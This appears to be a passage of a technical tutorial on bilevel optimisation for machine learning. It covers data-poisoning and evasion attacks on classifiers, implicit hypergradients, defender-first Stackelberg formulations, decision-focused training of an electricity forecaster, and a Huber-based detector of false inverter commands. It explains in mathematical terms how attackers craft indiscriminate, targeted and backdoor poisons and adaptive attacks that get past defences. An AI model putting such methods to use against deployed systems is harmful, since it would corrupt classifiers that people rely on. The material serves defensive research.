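# Bilevel optimisation for training classifiers against poisoned data and later attacks

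## Poisoned training data and optimisation problems with two levels

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as emails to spam or legitimate mail, or sensor readings to normal operation or intrusion. Engineers rarely write its rules by hand. They collect labelled examples, choose a model with adjustable numbers (its weights), and run a training algorithm that searches for the weights with the smallest loss, a measure of error on those examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the classifier. This has happened outside the laboratory. Biggio and Roli report in *Wild Patterns* (2017) that Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, after 16 hours because it had started to post racist remarks.

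Bilevel optimisation is the study of optimisation problems that have a second problem nested inside them. The outer problem fixes some settings, the inner problem is solved under those settings, and the outer objective depends on the inner solution. When the inner problem is training, the outer problem can be an attacker's choice of how to tamper with the data, or a defender's choice of a training procedure with the tampering in mind. The same form also applies outside security, for example to end-to-end training, in which a forecaster learns from the loss that results from decisions based on its forecasts.

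### Kinds of attack

A poisoning attack tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An evasion attack manipulates the input to a trained model without changing the model. Spam filters have faced both. Spammers evade a trained filter by misspelling the words that give them away and padding their messages with harmless ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a poisoning attack in which researchers trained a filter on spam messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then began to flag legitimate mail as spam.

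Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, sort poisoning by what the attacker wants from it:

- **Indiscriminate poisoning** lowers accuracy on inputs in general. The spam attack above is an example: the filter becomes so unreliable that people switch it off.
- **Targeted poisoning** causes errors on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A road-sign classifier might read one particular stop sign as a speed limit and every other sign correctly.
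- **Backdoor poisoning** ties the error to a trigger. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them as speed limits. The finished model handles clean images well, but it takes any stop sign with the patch on it for a speed limit.

NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in its taxonomy that require control of both the training data and the later input, because the attacker must add the trigger, such as a patch on a sign, to that input.

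The categories overlap a little. NIST's entry on indiscriminate poisoning includes attacks on intrusion detectors for industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining. The detector learns to treat such readings as normal and later fails to detect the real attack. The poisoning is only preparation for that attack, and a defender who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss the poisoning.

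In all of these attacks, the attacker has a budget that limits how many training points they may change, and by how much. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, express it as a fraction ε of the training set, so with N clean points, the attacker may add εN poisoned ones. A result about an attack or a defence means little unless the budget is stated. For instance, some attacks on deep networks make changes too small to see and keep every label correct, but they have to alter a large share of the training set. Cinà and colleagues doubt that attackers could control that much of the data in many real applications.

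### The two-level problem

Write λ for the outer variables and w for the inner ones. The general bilevel problem is then:

minimise F(λ, ŵ(λ)) over λ, where ŵ(λ) is the w that minimises G(λ, w).

F is the outer objective, G is the inner objective, and ŵ(λ) is the inner solution, which depends on λ. Either level may also have constraints.

A bilevel problem can be hard even when each level is easy on its own. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the outer objective is λ² − λw − w², which is convex in λ for any fixed w. A constraint in the inner problem forces w to equal λ. Substituting λ for w turns the outer objective into −λ², which is concave, so a search for the minimum moves λ towards the edges of its range. The tutorial therefore concentrates on problems whose inner solution is unique and whose inner constraints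 do not involve λ.

Poisoning fits the form with the attacker outside and the victim inside. Let D be the clean training data, V a clean validation set, P the poisoned points and L the loss:

maximise L(V, ŵ(P)) over all P within the budget, where ŵ(P) is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w).

Maximising a loss is the same as minimising its negative, so this is still the general problem. The victim trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned points, and the attacker evaluates the resulting classifier on clean data. Changing the outer objective changes the kind of attack. For targeted poisoning, Cinà and colleagues have the attacker minimise the sum of two losses. The first is the ordinary loss on clean data, which is kept low so that the attack goes unnoticed. The second is the loss on the chosen inputs under the labels the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the chosen inputs carry the trigger.

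*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) gives a simple example. Logistic regression is a classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The attacker injects a fixed number of points with labels decided in advance, and may set each feature anywhere between 0 and 1. The victim minimises the loss on all the data it has received plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. This penalty appears only in the inner problem because it is part of the victim's training procedure and not of the attacker's goal. It also makes the inner objective strongly convex, so exactly one set of weights minimises it and ŵ(P) is well defined, which is not guaranteed for deep networks.

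These problems assume a rather naive defender. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) explicitly assumes that the defender has no prior knowledge of the attack and so trains on every point.

### The hypergradient

Most methods for such problems improve λ in small steps, so they need to know how the outer objective responds to a small change in λ. But λ often affects the outer objective only through the inner solution. Poisoned points, for example, do not appear in the formula for the loss on clean data and affect it only by changing the weights. Lu and colleagues point out that a method that differentiates the outer loss directly, with the weights held constant, gets a gradient of zero and makes no progress.

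The derivative that does include the effect through the inner solution is the hypergradient. Implicit differentiation obtains it from the inner problem's optimality conditions. For a single λ and a single w, the chain rule gives

dF/dλ = ∂F/∂λ + (∂F/∂w) · (dŵ/dλ).

The only unknown is dŵ/dλ, the response of the inner solution. At an inner minimum the slope of G is zero, so ∂G/∂w = 0 at w = ŵ(λ). This remains true as λ varies, so the derivative of that slope with respect to λ is zero too:

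∂²G/∂λ∂w + (∂²G/∂w²) · (dŵ/dλ) = 0.

Solve for the response and put it back into the chain rule:

dF/dλ = ∂F/∂λ − (∂F/∂w) · (∂²G/∂λ∂w) / (∂²G/∂w²).

The calculation uses only derivatives at the solution, so it doesn't need a formula for ŵ(λ). With many weights, ∂²G/∂w² becomes a matrix, the Hessian, and the division becomes a system of linear equations. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) state in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* that the formula requires G to be twice continuously differentiable and its Hessian at the solution to be invertible. They add that people who train neural networks rarely run the inner problem to its minimum, so in practice the formula gives an approximation at the point training has reached.

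A one-weight example makes it possible to check all this by hand. Suppose the best fit to the training data is w = 2, perhaps because somebody has tampered with them. The defender also holds a trusted set, a small dataset that the defender assumes no attacker has altered, and its best fit is w = 1. Training minimises

G = (w − 2)²/2 + λw²/2,

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The outer loss, on the trusted set, is F = (w − 1)²/2.

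Setting the slope of G to zero gives (w − 2) + λw = 0, so ŵ = 2/(1 + λ). The ingredients of the hypergradient are ∂F/∂λ = 0, ∂F/∂w = w − 1, ∂²G/∂λ∂w = w and ∂²G/∂w² = 1 + λ. Hence

dF/dλ = −(w − 1) · w / (1 + λ).

At λ = 0 training returns w = 2, and the hypergradient is −(1 · 2)/1 = −2. Direct calculation agrees, since the outer loss falls from 0.5 at λ = 0 to about 0.4804 at λ = 0.01, a slope of roughly −1.96. The negative sign means that a stronger penalty reduces the outer loss. This holds until λ = 1, where w = 1 and both the outer loss and the hypergradient are zero.

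*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) omits the minus sign from the formula for the response of the weights. Without it, the result in this example would be +2, and a defender who trusted that result would weaken the penalty and make things worse.

Unrolling is the main alternative to implicit differentiation. It treats the inner training run as a chain of update steps, each dependent on λ, and applies the chain rule through them. In the example, gradient descent with a step size of one half, starting from w = 2 at λ = 0, gives an estimated hypergradient of −1 after one step, −1.5 after two and −1.75 after three, approaching the true value of −2. Stopping early therefore biases the estimate, which is only half the true value after one step. Running more steps takes more memory, because the method has to store the intermediate weights. Implicit differentiation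 needs only the final weights but must solve a linear system there. Many practitioners accept the bias. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), for example, derives the full implicit formula and then trains with a single unrolled step. Unrolling also has the advantage that it differentiates the training that actually took place and does not require that training reached a minimum.

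### Who moves first

Bilevel optimisation began in the economic theory of competition. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a game in which a leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it and makes the best reply. To choose well, the leader has to work out that reply beforehand. The leader's decision is the outer problem, and the follower's reply is the inner problem.

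In the poisoning problem above, the attacker leads. This order is right for measuring how much damage an attack can do to an unsuspecting defender, but the defender can only run the usual training. Lu and colleagues observe that the order can be reversed, that both orders are realistic depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning, and that the choice considerably affected their results. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) puts the defender in the lead in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server. The defender commits to a policy for handling those updates, and attackers adapt to it.

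This matters because a defence changes what a competent attacker does. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) criticises earlier two-level attacks for assuming that no defender is present. Those attacks place their points wherever they do the most harm, which makes the points easy to detect, so a filter that discards points by distance looks very effective. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose less conspicuous positions. Researchers studying evasion have long made the same mistake. NIST cites a study by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

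A full account of defence against poisoning therefore has three levels. The defender chooses a training procedure: a penalty, a filter, a weighting of the data. The attacker sees it and answers with poisoned data, within the budget. Then training runs on what the attacker has left behind. In symbols, with λ now standing for the defender's procedure:

minimise L(V, ŵ(λ, P̂)) over λ,
where P̂ is the attacker's best reply to λ within the budget,
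and ŵ(λ, P) is the result of training with procedure λ on D ∪ P.

If the model must also withstand evasion after deployment, there is a further move at the end.

In the one-weight example so far, the tampered data had a fixed best fit of 2. The middle level lets the attacker choose this number, a, anywhere between 0.5 and 2, with clean data corresponding to 1. Training now returns w = a/(1 + λ). The defender chose λ = 1 in the two-level problem by assuming a = 2. An attacker who learns of this can switch to a = 0.5, so that training returns w = 0.25 and the outer loss rises from zero to about 0.28. Against an attacker who responds to the penalty, the defender's best choice is λ = 0.25, a quarter of the two-level solution. The two extreme attacks, a = 2 and a = 0.5, then each cause a loss of 0.18, and no other penalty has a lower worst-case loss.

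The three-level version is also harder to solve, even in an example this small. As λ passes 0.25, the attacker's best reply jumps from 2 to 0.5. The outer loss has a corner at the defender's optimum, so the hypergradient doesn't exist there.

With real models, each evaluation of the defender's choice would require finding a best attack, and each candidate attack would require training a model. Practical designs cut the three levels to two, and it matters which level they drop or simplify. Often it is the attacker's level, and the defender takes the poisoned data as given and tunes the training procedure on a trusted set, as in the λ = 1 solution. This is sensible if the tampering is over but risky if the attacker can return.

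Another shortcut gives the attacker and the training algorithm the same loss, which the attacker maximises and the training algorithm minimises. This makes the hypergradient much easier to compute. The gradient of the shared loss with respect to the weights is zero at the inner minimum, so the response term drops out, leaving only ∂F/∂λ. Lu and colleagues warn that such an attacker raises the loss on the poisoned training set, which need not reflect the effect on test data. Poisoned points that the model fails to fit would raise the shared loss without doing much harm to test performance.

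An attacker can also hold the model fixed while optimising the poisons, rather than retraining it as they change. Lu and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues both discuss a method of this kind by Geiping and colleagues, which starts from a model already trained on clean data and chooses poison points whose gradients resemble those of the attacker's objective. Although this is a crude approximation of training, Cinà and colleagues report that the attack works on deep networks trained from scratch, even with large training sets.

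Occasionally, a two-level problem reduces exactly to a single level. Biggio and Roli cite a result by Xu and colleagues on the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. If an adversary can shift the training points by a bounded amount, the worst shift has an exact formula, and training against it amounts to ordinary training with a particular penalty on the weights. The result applies only to linear models and small shifts of existing points, a much narrower setting than that of the poisoning attacks above.

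Biggio and Roli have a more basic reservation about the whole approach, which is that real attackers do not follow agreed rules and may have objectives other than those the designer wrote into the middle level. Even an exact solution to all three levels could therefore prepare the classifier for the wrong attacker. Biggio and Roli suggest checking the model of the attacker against attacks observed in practice and revising it accordingly.

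## An electricity forecaster trained on the cost of its decisions

Suppose demand for electricity is 100 units on 90% of days and 200 units on the other 10%, and no one can tell in advance which kind of day is coming. Every unit of shortage costs 50 and every unit of surplus costs 0.5. A forecaster trained to minimise squared error predicts the average demand, 110. If the grid operator supplies 110, an ordinary day ends with a surplus of 10 units, which costs 5, and a busy day ends with a shortage of 90 units, which costs 4,500. The average cost is 454.5 a day, compared with 45 if the operator supplies 200 every day.

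110 is exactly right as an estimate of average demand, but it leads to a bad decision because squared error penalises forecasts that are too low and too high equally, while the operator pays a hundred times more for a shortage than for a surplus. End-to-end training removes this mismatch by using the operator's cost as the training loss. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, worked out how to do this when the decision is the solution of an optimisation problem. Their work involves a forecaster and an operator but no attacker, so it shows the two-level structure in a fairly simple form.

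The operator could instead keep the accurate forecaster and change how it uses the forecasts to set supply. One more unit of supply costs 0.5 if demand turns out lower and saves 50 if demand turns out higher. Adding units therefore lowers the expected cost until the probability that supply covers demand reaches 50/50.5, or about 99%. This is the solution to the newsvendor problem, the classic question of how much stock to order. Liu (2026) uses it in *Decision-Focused Learning* to show that the average can be the wrong quantity to predict. In the example, the right quantity is the 99th percentile of demand, which is 200.

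Calculating a percentile requires a forecast of the whole distribution, though, and the model's distribution may have the wrong shape. Suppose the forecaster always outputs a normal distribution (a bell curve) and gets the mean, 110, and the standard deviation, 30, exactly right. The 99th percentile of that curve is about 180, and supplying 180 costs about 136 on average, three times the minimum. End-to-end training finds adjustments such as raising the mean to 130, which makes the forecast less accurate but leads the operator to supply 200, at an average cost of 45.

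### The task loss

Let x be what the operator knows beforehand, such as the weather forecast, y the demand, z the amount supplied and f(y, z) the resulting cost. A forecaster with weights θ turns x into a probability distribution p(y | x; θ). Training then solves

minimise the average of f(y, z*(x; θ)) over real pairs of x and y, over θ,
where z*(x; θ) is the z that minimises the average of f(y, z) over y drawn from p(y | x; θ).

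Donti and colleagues call the outer objective the task loss. Training is the outer problem here, whereas it was the inner one in the poisoning problem. The inner problem is the operator's decision, which may have constraints, such as a limit on how fast generators can change their output.

The response term stays in the hypergradient even though the same cost f appears at both levels, unlike in the case where an attacker and a training algorithm shared a loss. It stays because the inner level averages f over the forecast, while the outer level averages it over actual demand. A decision that is optimal under the forecast can therefore still be improved for actual demand, and the task loss measures by how much.

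Each training step forecasts demand, solves for the best decision under that forecast, and changes θ in the direction that would have reduced the decision's cost given the actual demand. Donti and colleagues note that in practice one would usually minimise a weighted combination of the task loss and an ordinary measure of forecast accuracy.

A more radical option is to drop the forecast and train a network to output the decision directly. Donti and colleagues argue that this needs more data, because the network has to learn from examples what is already written into the optimisation problem. In their grid experiment, such a network could not learn to keep its decisions within the generators' limits.

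### Differentiating through the decision

The training step needs dz*/dθ, the response of the decision to the forecaster's weights, which implicit differentiation supplies. In the example with the bell curve, let m be its mean and F(z) the probability it gives to demand of z or less. The slope of the expected cost in z is 0.5F(z) − 50(1 − F(z)), so at the best decision

50.5F(z) − 50 = 0.

Raising m by one unit shifts the whole curve up by one unit, and z must rise by one unit to keep this equation true, so dz*/dm = 1. In reality, an extra unit of supply anywhere between 100 and 200 changes the average cost by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.55. The hypergradient is the product of these two derivatives, −4.55 × 1. Because it is negative, gradient descent raises the mean until it reaches about 130, where supply reaches 200. The gradient of the squared error is already zero at a mean of 110.

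Constraints complicate this, because the slope of the cost need not be zero at a constrained minimum. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions take the place of the zero-slope condition. For the problem of minimising f(z) subject to g(z) ≤ 0, they introduce a multiplier ν, which measures how much the constraint is costing, and require that

- g(z) ≤ 0, so the decision is allowed;
- ν ≥ 0;
- ν · g(z) = 0, so the multiplier is zero unless the constraint is binding;
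- f′(z) + ν · g′(z) = 0, so the cost and the constraint balance.

For convex problems that satisfy mild technical conditions, a decision is optimal exactly when some ν makes all four true. The two equations stay true as the forecast changes, so differentiating them gives linear equations for how z and ν respond.

Suppose the plant in the example cannot produce more than 150 units, so that g(z) = z − 150. Differentiating the third condition with respect to m gives

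(z − 150) · dν/dm + ν · dz/dm = 0.

When the best supply is below 150, ν is zero, so dν/dm must be zero, and the fourth condition gives dz/dm = 1 as before. When the operator would like to supply more than 150, z stays at 150 and ν is positive, so dz/dm = 0. A small change in the forecast then has no effect on the decision, and the forecaster receives no training signal from that day. But when a limit on the change between consecutive hours binds, the supplies in those hours move together, so the forecast for one hour affects the supply in both.

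For the 24-hour schedule, Donti and colleagues repeatedly replaced the cost with a quadratic approximation and solved the resulting problem until the schedule stopped changing. They then differentiated the KKT conditions of the last approximation. A component like this, which solves an optimisation problem and returns the derivatives of the solution, is called a differentiable optimisation layer and can be used in a neural network like any other layer. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from a 2009 method for unconstrained quadratic problems to OptNet, a layer that handles quadratic problems with constraints and which Donti and colleagues built on, and then to a 2019 layer for general convex problems based on the modelling tool CVXPY.

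The layers can be slow. When Cristian and colleagues timed both on electricity scheduling, OptNet took 1.54 seconds with 24 variables and 35.47 with 144, while the CVXPY layer took 2.32 and 3.19 seconds. Their own method, which trains a neural network to approximate the solution, took about a tenth of a second at either size. In a setup close to Donti and colleagues' scheduling task, it cut the time for one pass through the training data from 5.33 seconds to 1.45, and the cost of the resulting decisions rose by less than 5%.

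### The three experiments

Donti and colleagues' main experiment used more than eight years of data from a real electrical grid. The operator had to set generation for each of the next 24 hours, and output could change by at most 0.4 units from one hour to the next. The penalty was 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of surplus, as in the opening example. The objective also included half the squared difference between supply and demand, which the example leaves out.

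The forecaster was a neural network with two hidden layers. It predicted the mean load for each hour from the previous day's load and temperature, the next day's temperature forecast and calendar information. Donti and colleagues assumed that actual load was normally distributed around this mean with a constant variance. They knew this was false, but the assumption is common and makes the calculations easy. They trained the network for accuracy on seven years of data, adjusted it to reduce the task loss, and tested it on the following 1.75 years.

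Over 10 runs, the network trained end to end had a task loss 38.6% lower than the network trained only for accuracy, although the latter's forecasts were more accurate. A third network used a simpler method, minimising squared error but periodically giving more weight to training examples that had led to expensive decisions. The end-to-end network's task loss was only 8.6% lower than this one's. The two figures imply that reweighting alone achieved about 85% of the saving, though its results varied greatly between runs. Reweighting also works only when each decision has its own separate cost, which was true here but often isn't.

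The second experiment concerned a large battery used to buy electricity when prices are low and sell it when they are high. Sudden spikes make prices hard to predict. Donti and colleagues trained on about five years of prices and tested on one year, with four settings of the penalties for wearing out the battery and for letting its charge stray from half full. End-to-end training had the lower average loss in all four settings, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. Its results also varied less between runs. In one setting it had a loss of 96 with a spread of 30, against 131 with a spread of 145 for the network trained for accuracy. Donti and colleagues suggest that the end-to-end forecaster hedges against price spikes.

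The third experiment was an artificial stock-ordering problem in which the true relationship between the inputs and demand was known. When both this relationship and the forecaster were linear, ordinary likelihood training, which chooses the weights that make the observed data most probable, did best. A more flexible forecaster trained by likelihood needed more data to find the linear relationship, and with less data, end-to-end training did better. When the true relationship was nonlinear and the forecaster linear, likelihood training did very badly. End-to-end training did much better by finding a different linear model, which was wrong in places where errors cost little.

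### Linear programmes

The method trains by gradient descent, so it needs decisions that change smoothly with the forecast. Many practical decisions don't, including solutions to linear programmes, which minimise a linear cost subject to linear constraints. The allowed decisions form a shape with flat sides and corners, and at least one corner is always optimal. A small change in the predicted costs usually leaves the same corner optimal, so the derivative of the decision is zero and gives gradient descent no direction for improving the forecast. Where two corners tie, the decision jumps from one to the other and has no derivative.

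A forecast with a larger error can lead to a better decision. Suppose a driver must choose between road A, which takes 10 minutes, and road B, which takes 12. If a forecaster predicts 10 and 30, it is wrong by 18 minutes about road B, but the driver still takes the faster road. If it predicts 10 and 9, it is wrong by only 3 minutes, but the driver takes road B and loses 2 minutes. Small changes to either forecast don't change which road the driver takes, so they don't change the time lost.

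Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define a loss for such problems. If c is the vector of true costs, ĉ the prediction and z*(ĉ) the best decision under the prediction, the "smart predict-then-optimize" loss, or SPO loss, is

c · z*(ĉ) − c · z*(c).

This is the extra cost of acting on the prediction instead of the truth, which other researchers call regret. In the road example it is 2 when the forecast ranks the roads wrongly and 0 when it ranks them correctly. Because it is flat with a jump, Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it in training with an upper bound that they call the SPO+ loss:

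(the largest value of (c − 2ĉ) · z over all allowed z) + 2ĉ · z*(c) − c · z*(c).

They reach it in three steps. The SPO loss takes the worst case over decisions that are optimal under the prediction. They first extend that worst case to every feasible decision, with a multiplier on the predicted cost that keeps the loss unchanged. They then fix the multiplier at 2. Finally, they replace the lowest predicted cost with the predicted cost of the truly optimal decision, which is at least as high.

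For the two roads, the formula reduces to max(0, 2 − 2d), where d is the predicted time for road B minus the predicted time for road A. If the forecast is 10 minutes for road A and 9 for road B, then d = −1 and the SPO+ loss is 4, above the true loss of 2. The slope with respect to d is −2, so training raises road B's predicted time relative to road A's. The loss reaches zero when d reaches one minute, half the true gap.

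Elmachtoub and Grigas show that classification is a special case. With two classes and a suitable set of decisions, the SPO loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the SPO+ loss becomes the hinge loss used to train support vector machines. They also prove that minimising the SPO+ loss minimises the SPO loss too if the distribution of the data is fully known and the distribution of costs is continuous and symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) adds bounds on how much SPO loss can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum.

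Another remedy is to add a small quadratic term to the decision problem's objective. The solution then varies smoothly with the predicted costs, so a differentiable optimisation layer can compute its gradient. However, the forecaster then trains on a slightly different problem from the one its forecasts will be used to solve.

### When end-to-end training beats two-stage training

Two-stage training fits the forecaster for accuracy and brings in the decision only afterwards. One solid argument for this approach is Liu's bound for linear costs, under which the regret is at most the forecast error multiplied by the size of the set of allowed decisions. A sufficiently accurate forecast therefore always leads to a good decision. But a good decision does not require an accurate forecast, as the forecast of 30 minutes for road B showed, so a model that cannot be accurate everywhere may still support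 good decisions.

According to Liu's tutorial, end-to-end training can do better when the class of models doesn't contain the true relationship, for instance when a straight line has to fit a curve. When the class does contain it, end-to-end training may need more data to reach the same quality of decision.

An example of Liu's helps explain both halves. One route has a fixed cost of 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions x. The decision depends only on the value of x at which the second route becomes better. That value is about 1, but a line fitted by least squares puts it at 4, because the relationship between x and cost is curved and points far from the crossing distort the fit. Training on the decision loss largely ignores how well the line fits those distant points. If the relationship were straight, though, they would help locate the crossing, and ignoring them would waste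 data.

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test in *Decision-Focused Learning*, comparing eleven methods, including two-stage training as a baseline, on seven problems. On a shortest-path problem with a linear forecaster, they varied how far the true costs departed from a linear relationship. Two-stage training had the lowest regret when the relationship was linear. At the setting furthest from linear, all but one of the end-to-end methods beat it.

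The other problems gave less regular results:

- In a task that required finding paths across maps from a video game, with a neural network predicting travel costs from images, every end-to-end method that could be run beat two-stage training by a wide margin.
- In choosing a portfolio of investments under a limit on risk, four of the end-to-end methods did worse than two-stage training. Mandi and colleagues suspect that these methods, designed for linear constraints, do not suit a quadratic one.
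- In scheduling jobs to save energy, two methods that ignored the requirement for whole-number decisions did poorly, as did two that trained the model to rank decisions.

No method was best in every test. The approach of Elmachtoub and Grigas was the most consistent, though often not the best. On the energy-scheduling problem, each pass through the data took nearly 100 times as long as with two-stage training, because every training example required solving the decision problem again. Methods that mostly reused stored solutions were considerably faster.

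Mandi and colleagues also mention a study of delivery routes that found no advantage for end-to-end training and attributed this to having fewer than 200 training instances. That fits Liu's account of slower learning, though one study with little data isn't enough to confirm it. The earlier surveys they list include a short 2021 review by Kotary, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Wilder, which covers end-to-end training within a wider discussion of putting optimisation problems inside neural networks.

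The reviews that the NIPS 2017 conference published with Donti and colleagues' paper raise further doubts. One reviewer objected that nothing guaranteed convergence to the right forecast, even when the model could represent it. This reviewer later raised the paper's score but remained unconvinced that the method would be useful where the objective is not convex. Another asked how far a model trained for one task would overfit to it and fail on a slightly different one.

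The opening example suggests that the second worry is justified. Suppose surplus becomes as expensive as shortage, at 50 a unit. The operator should then supply the median of the forecast. With the accurate bell curve, the median is 110 and the average cost is 900. With the curve that end-to-end training moved to 130, the average cost is 1,700, so the forecaster has to be retrained when the penalties change.

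### Corrupted training data

End-to-end training is not in itself a defence against poisoning, and it can make a model more vulnerable, because a few records that imply very expensive mistakes may dominate the task loss. In 100 recorded days from the opening example, demand is 100 on 90 days and 200 on the other 10. If an attacker adds two invented days with a demand of 1,000, the supply that minimises the average cost over all 102 records jumps from 200 to 1,000, which raises the average cost on real days from 45 to 445. The squared-error forecast rises only from 110 to about 127, which happens to reduce the operator's real cost. A filter would easily catch a demand of 1,000, but two invented days at 300 would still raise the cost of the end-to-end decision from 45 to 95.

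Mandi and colleagues describe two 2023 studies on this subject. Kinsey and colleagues showed that poisoning attacks on end-to-end models can be effective but require a lot of computation. An attacker can avoid much of this difficulty by designing the poison against a two-stage model, since such attacks can transfer to end-to-end models. Johnson-Yu and colleagues studied errors in the labels and proposed training as a Stackelberg game, in which an imagined adversary alters the labels to raise regret and the forecaster adjusts its weights to lower it.

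More recent work supplements the corrupted data with a trusted set. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, first fit a forecaster to all the training data by squared error. For each example in the trusted set, they find the nearest boundary at which the predicted costs would lead to a different decision. They then use implicit differentiation to estimate how giving a training point more weight would move the prediction relative to that boundary. They increase the weight of points that make correct decisions more secure or push wrong decisions towards changing, and reduce the weight of the others. They then refit the forecaster, and can repeat the procedure. Distance to a boundary changes smoothly with the forecast, so the method avoids the zero gradients of regret.

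They tested it on shortest paths across a 4 × 4 grid, using 400 training examples, a fifth of them corrupted, and 100 trusted examples. The forecaster was linear, and the true costs followed a linear relationship or a polynomial of degree 2 or 4. The table gives the average regret, which is only comparable within a column because the scale of the costs differs between columns.

| Training | Linear | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
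|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no reweighting | 1.003 | 0.572 | 0.348 |
| The same, then SPO+ on the trusted set | 1.004 | 0.541 | 0.320 |
| Squared error on the trusted set alone | 0.999 | 0.528 | 0.378 |
| Five rounds of decision-based reweighting | 0.944 | 0.486 | 0.290 |
| Squared error on uncorrupted data | 0.851 | 0.397 | 0.234 |

Reweighting undid 39% of the damage in the linear case and about half in the others. In the SPO+ row, end-to-end training on the trusted set brought no gain when the linear model was correct and a moderate gain when it was not, which is consistent with Liu's account. In a separate test with a neural network as the forecaster, five rounds of reweighting raised regret from 1.432 to 1.451, while a simpler version with a single round lowered it to 1.396. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated influence of each point build up over the rounds.

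Reweighting is useful only when the trusted set is of intermediate size. When the set was very small, ordinary training on all the data did better, and when it was large enough, training on the trusted set alone did best. A defender may not know in advance which sizes fall in between.

The corruption in these experiments was random noise, which is much easier to defend against than an attack. Random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can push every altered point the same way. Zhang and colleagues prove that corrupted points tend to receive lower scores when the corruption pushes costs in a harmful direction, but the proof assumes that the direction was chosen without knowledge of the trusted set or the fitted model. An adaptive attack would break that assumption, for example by selecting poisoned points that receive high scores.

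## A power-grid intrusion detector trained for poisoned data and false commands

Rooftop solar panels and home batteries feed varying amounts of power into local grids, and sudden changes can push the voltage out of its safe range. To prevent this, utilities increasingly use a distributed energy resource management system (DERMS), a central controller that reads measurements from the network and sends commands to the inverters that connect panels and batteries to the grid. A command might tell an inverter how much power to deliver. An attacker who falsifies these commands can cause voltage swings that damage substations and household equipment.

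ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks*, designed a detector that has to recognise false commands even if an attacker has altered the records it learned from. The altered records are the poisoning attack, and the authors treat the false commands as evasion attacks. From end-to-end training they took the principle that a model's later task should guide its training. Here, though, the task directly sets only two numbers, and a robust regression determines the rest.

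### Expected commands and alarms

The detector runs at the inverter. An attacker who has altered the controller's software can make false commands look legitimate to a central monitor, but a detector that relies on local measurements is harder to deceive. Inverters have little computing power, so the model is linear:

expected command = α₁ + α₂ · (active power demand) + α₃ · (reactive power demand) + α₄ · (maximum output of the inverter).

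Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and affects the voltage. The expected command is α · x, where x is the four inputs (the first is always 1) and α is the four coefficients. The detector compares this with the command p that arrives and raises an alarm if the absolute value of the residual r = α · x − p exceeds a threshold τ.

Jain, Sahani and Liu proposed a detector of this kind in 2021 and fitted α by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared residuals. A few badly altered commands can greatly change such a fit. Suppose conditions never change, so α is a single number, the expected command. The training records contain four genuine commands, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and one poisoned command, 5.0. Least squares returns their average, 1.8. When the detector later receives a genuine command of 1.0 and a false one of 1.9, the residuals are 0.8 and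 0.1 in size. Any threshold low enough to catch the false command also triggers an alarm on the genuine one.

ul Abdeen and colleagues assume that the defender has two datasets. The larger one has 1,000 records of conditions and commands, an unknown share of them poisoned, with nothing to indicate which. The smaller one is a trusted set of 200 records, each with a label for honest or false that experts have checked. A fifth of the trusted records are false commands.

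### A correction for every record

The inner problem fits α to the large dataset and allows for tampering by giving each record i its own correction δᵢ:

minimise ½ Σ (α · xᵢ − pᵢ + δᵢ)² + λ Σ |δᵢ| over α and δ.

Without the second term, the corrections could absorb every error and the data would have no influence on α. The penalty λ keeps most corrections at exactly zero, so only records that fit badly receive a nonzero one.

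For a fixed α, each correction has a simple formula. If the residual is no larger than λ, the best correction is zero. If it is larger, the best correction shrinks it to exactly λ. Putting this back into the objective removes δ and leaves a loss that depends only on the residual:

- r²/2 if |r| ≤ λ;
- λ|r| − λ²/2 if |r| > λ.

This is the Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. It grows quadratically for small errors, as least squares does, but only linearly for large ones. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (2023) describes it as a compromise between squared and absolute error. Minimising squared error gives the mean, which outliers distort, while minimising absolute error gives the median, which resists outliers but may differ from the mean even on clean data.

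In the example with λ = 0.5, the four honest commands lie within λ of the fit and the poisoned one lies far above it. The slope of the total loss is then

(α − 0.9) + (α − 1.0) + (α − 1.0) + (α − 1.1) − 0.5 = 0,

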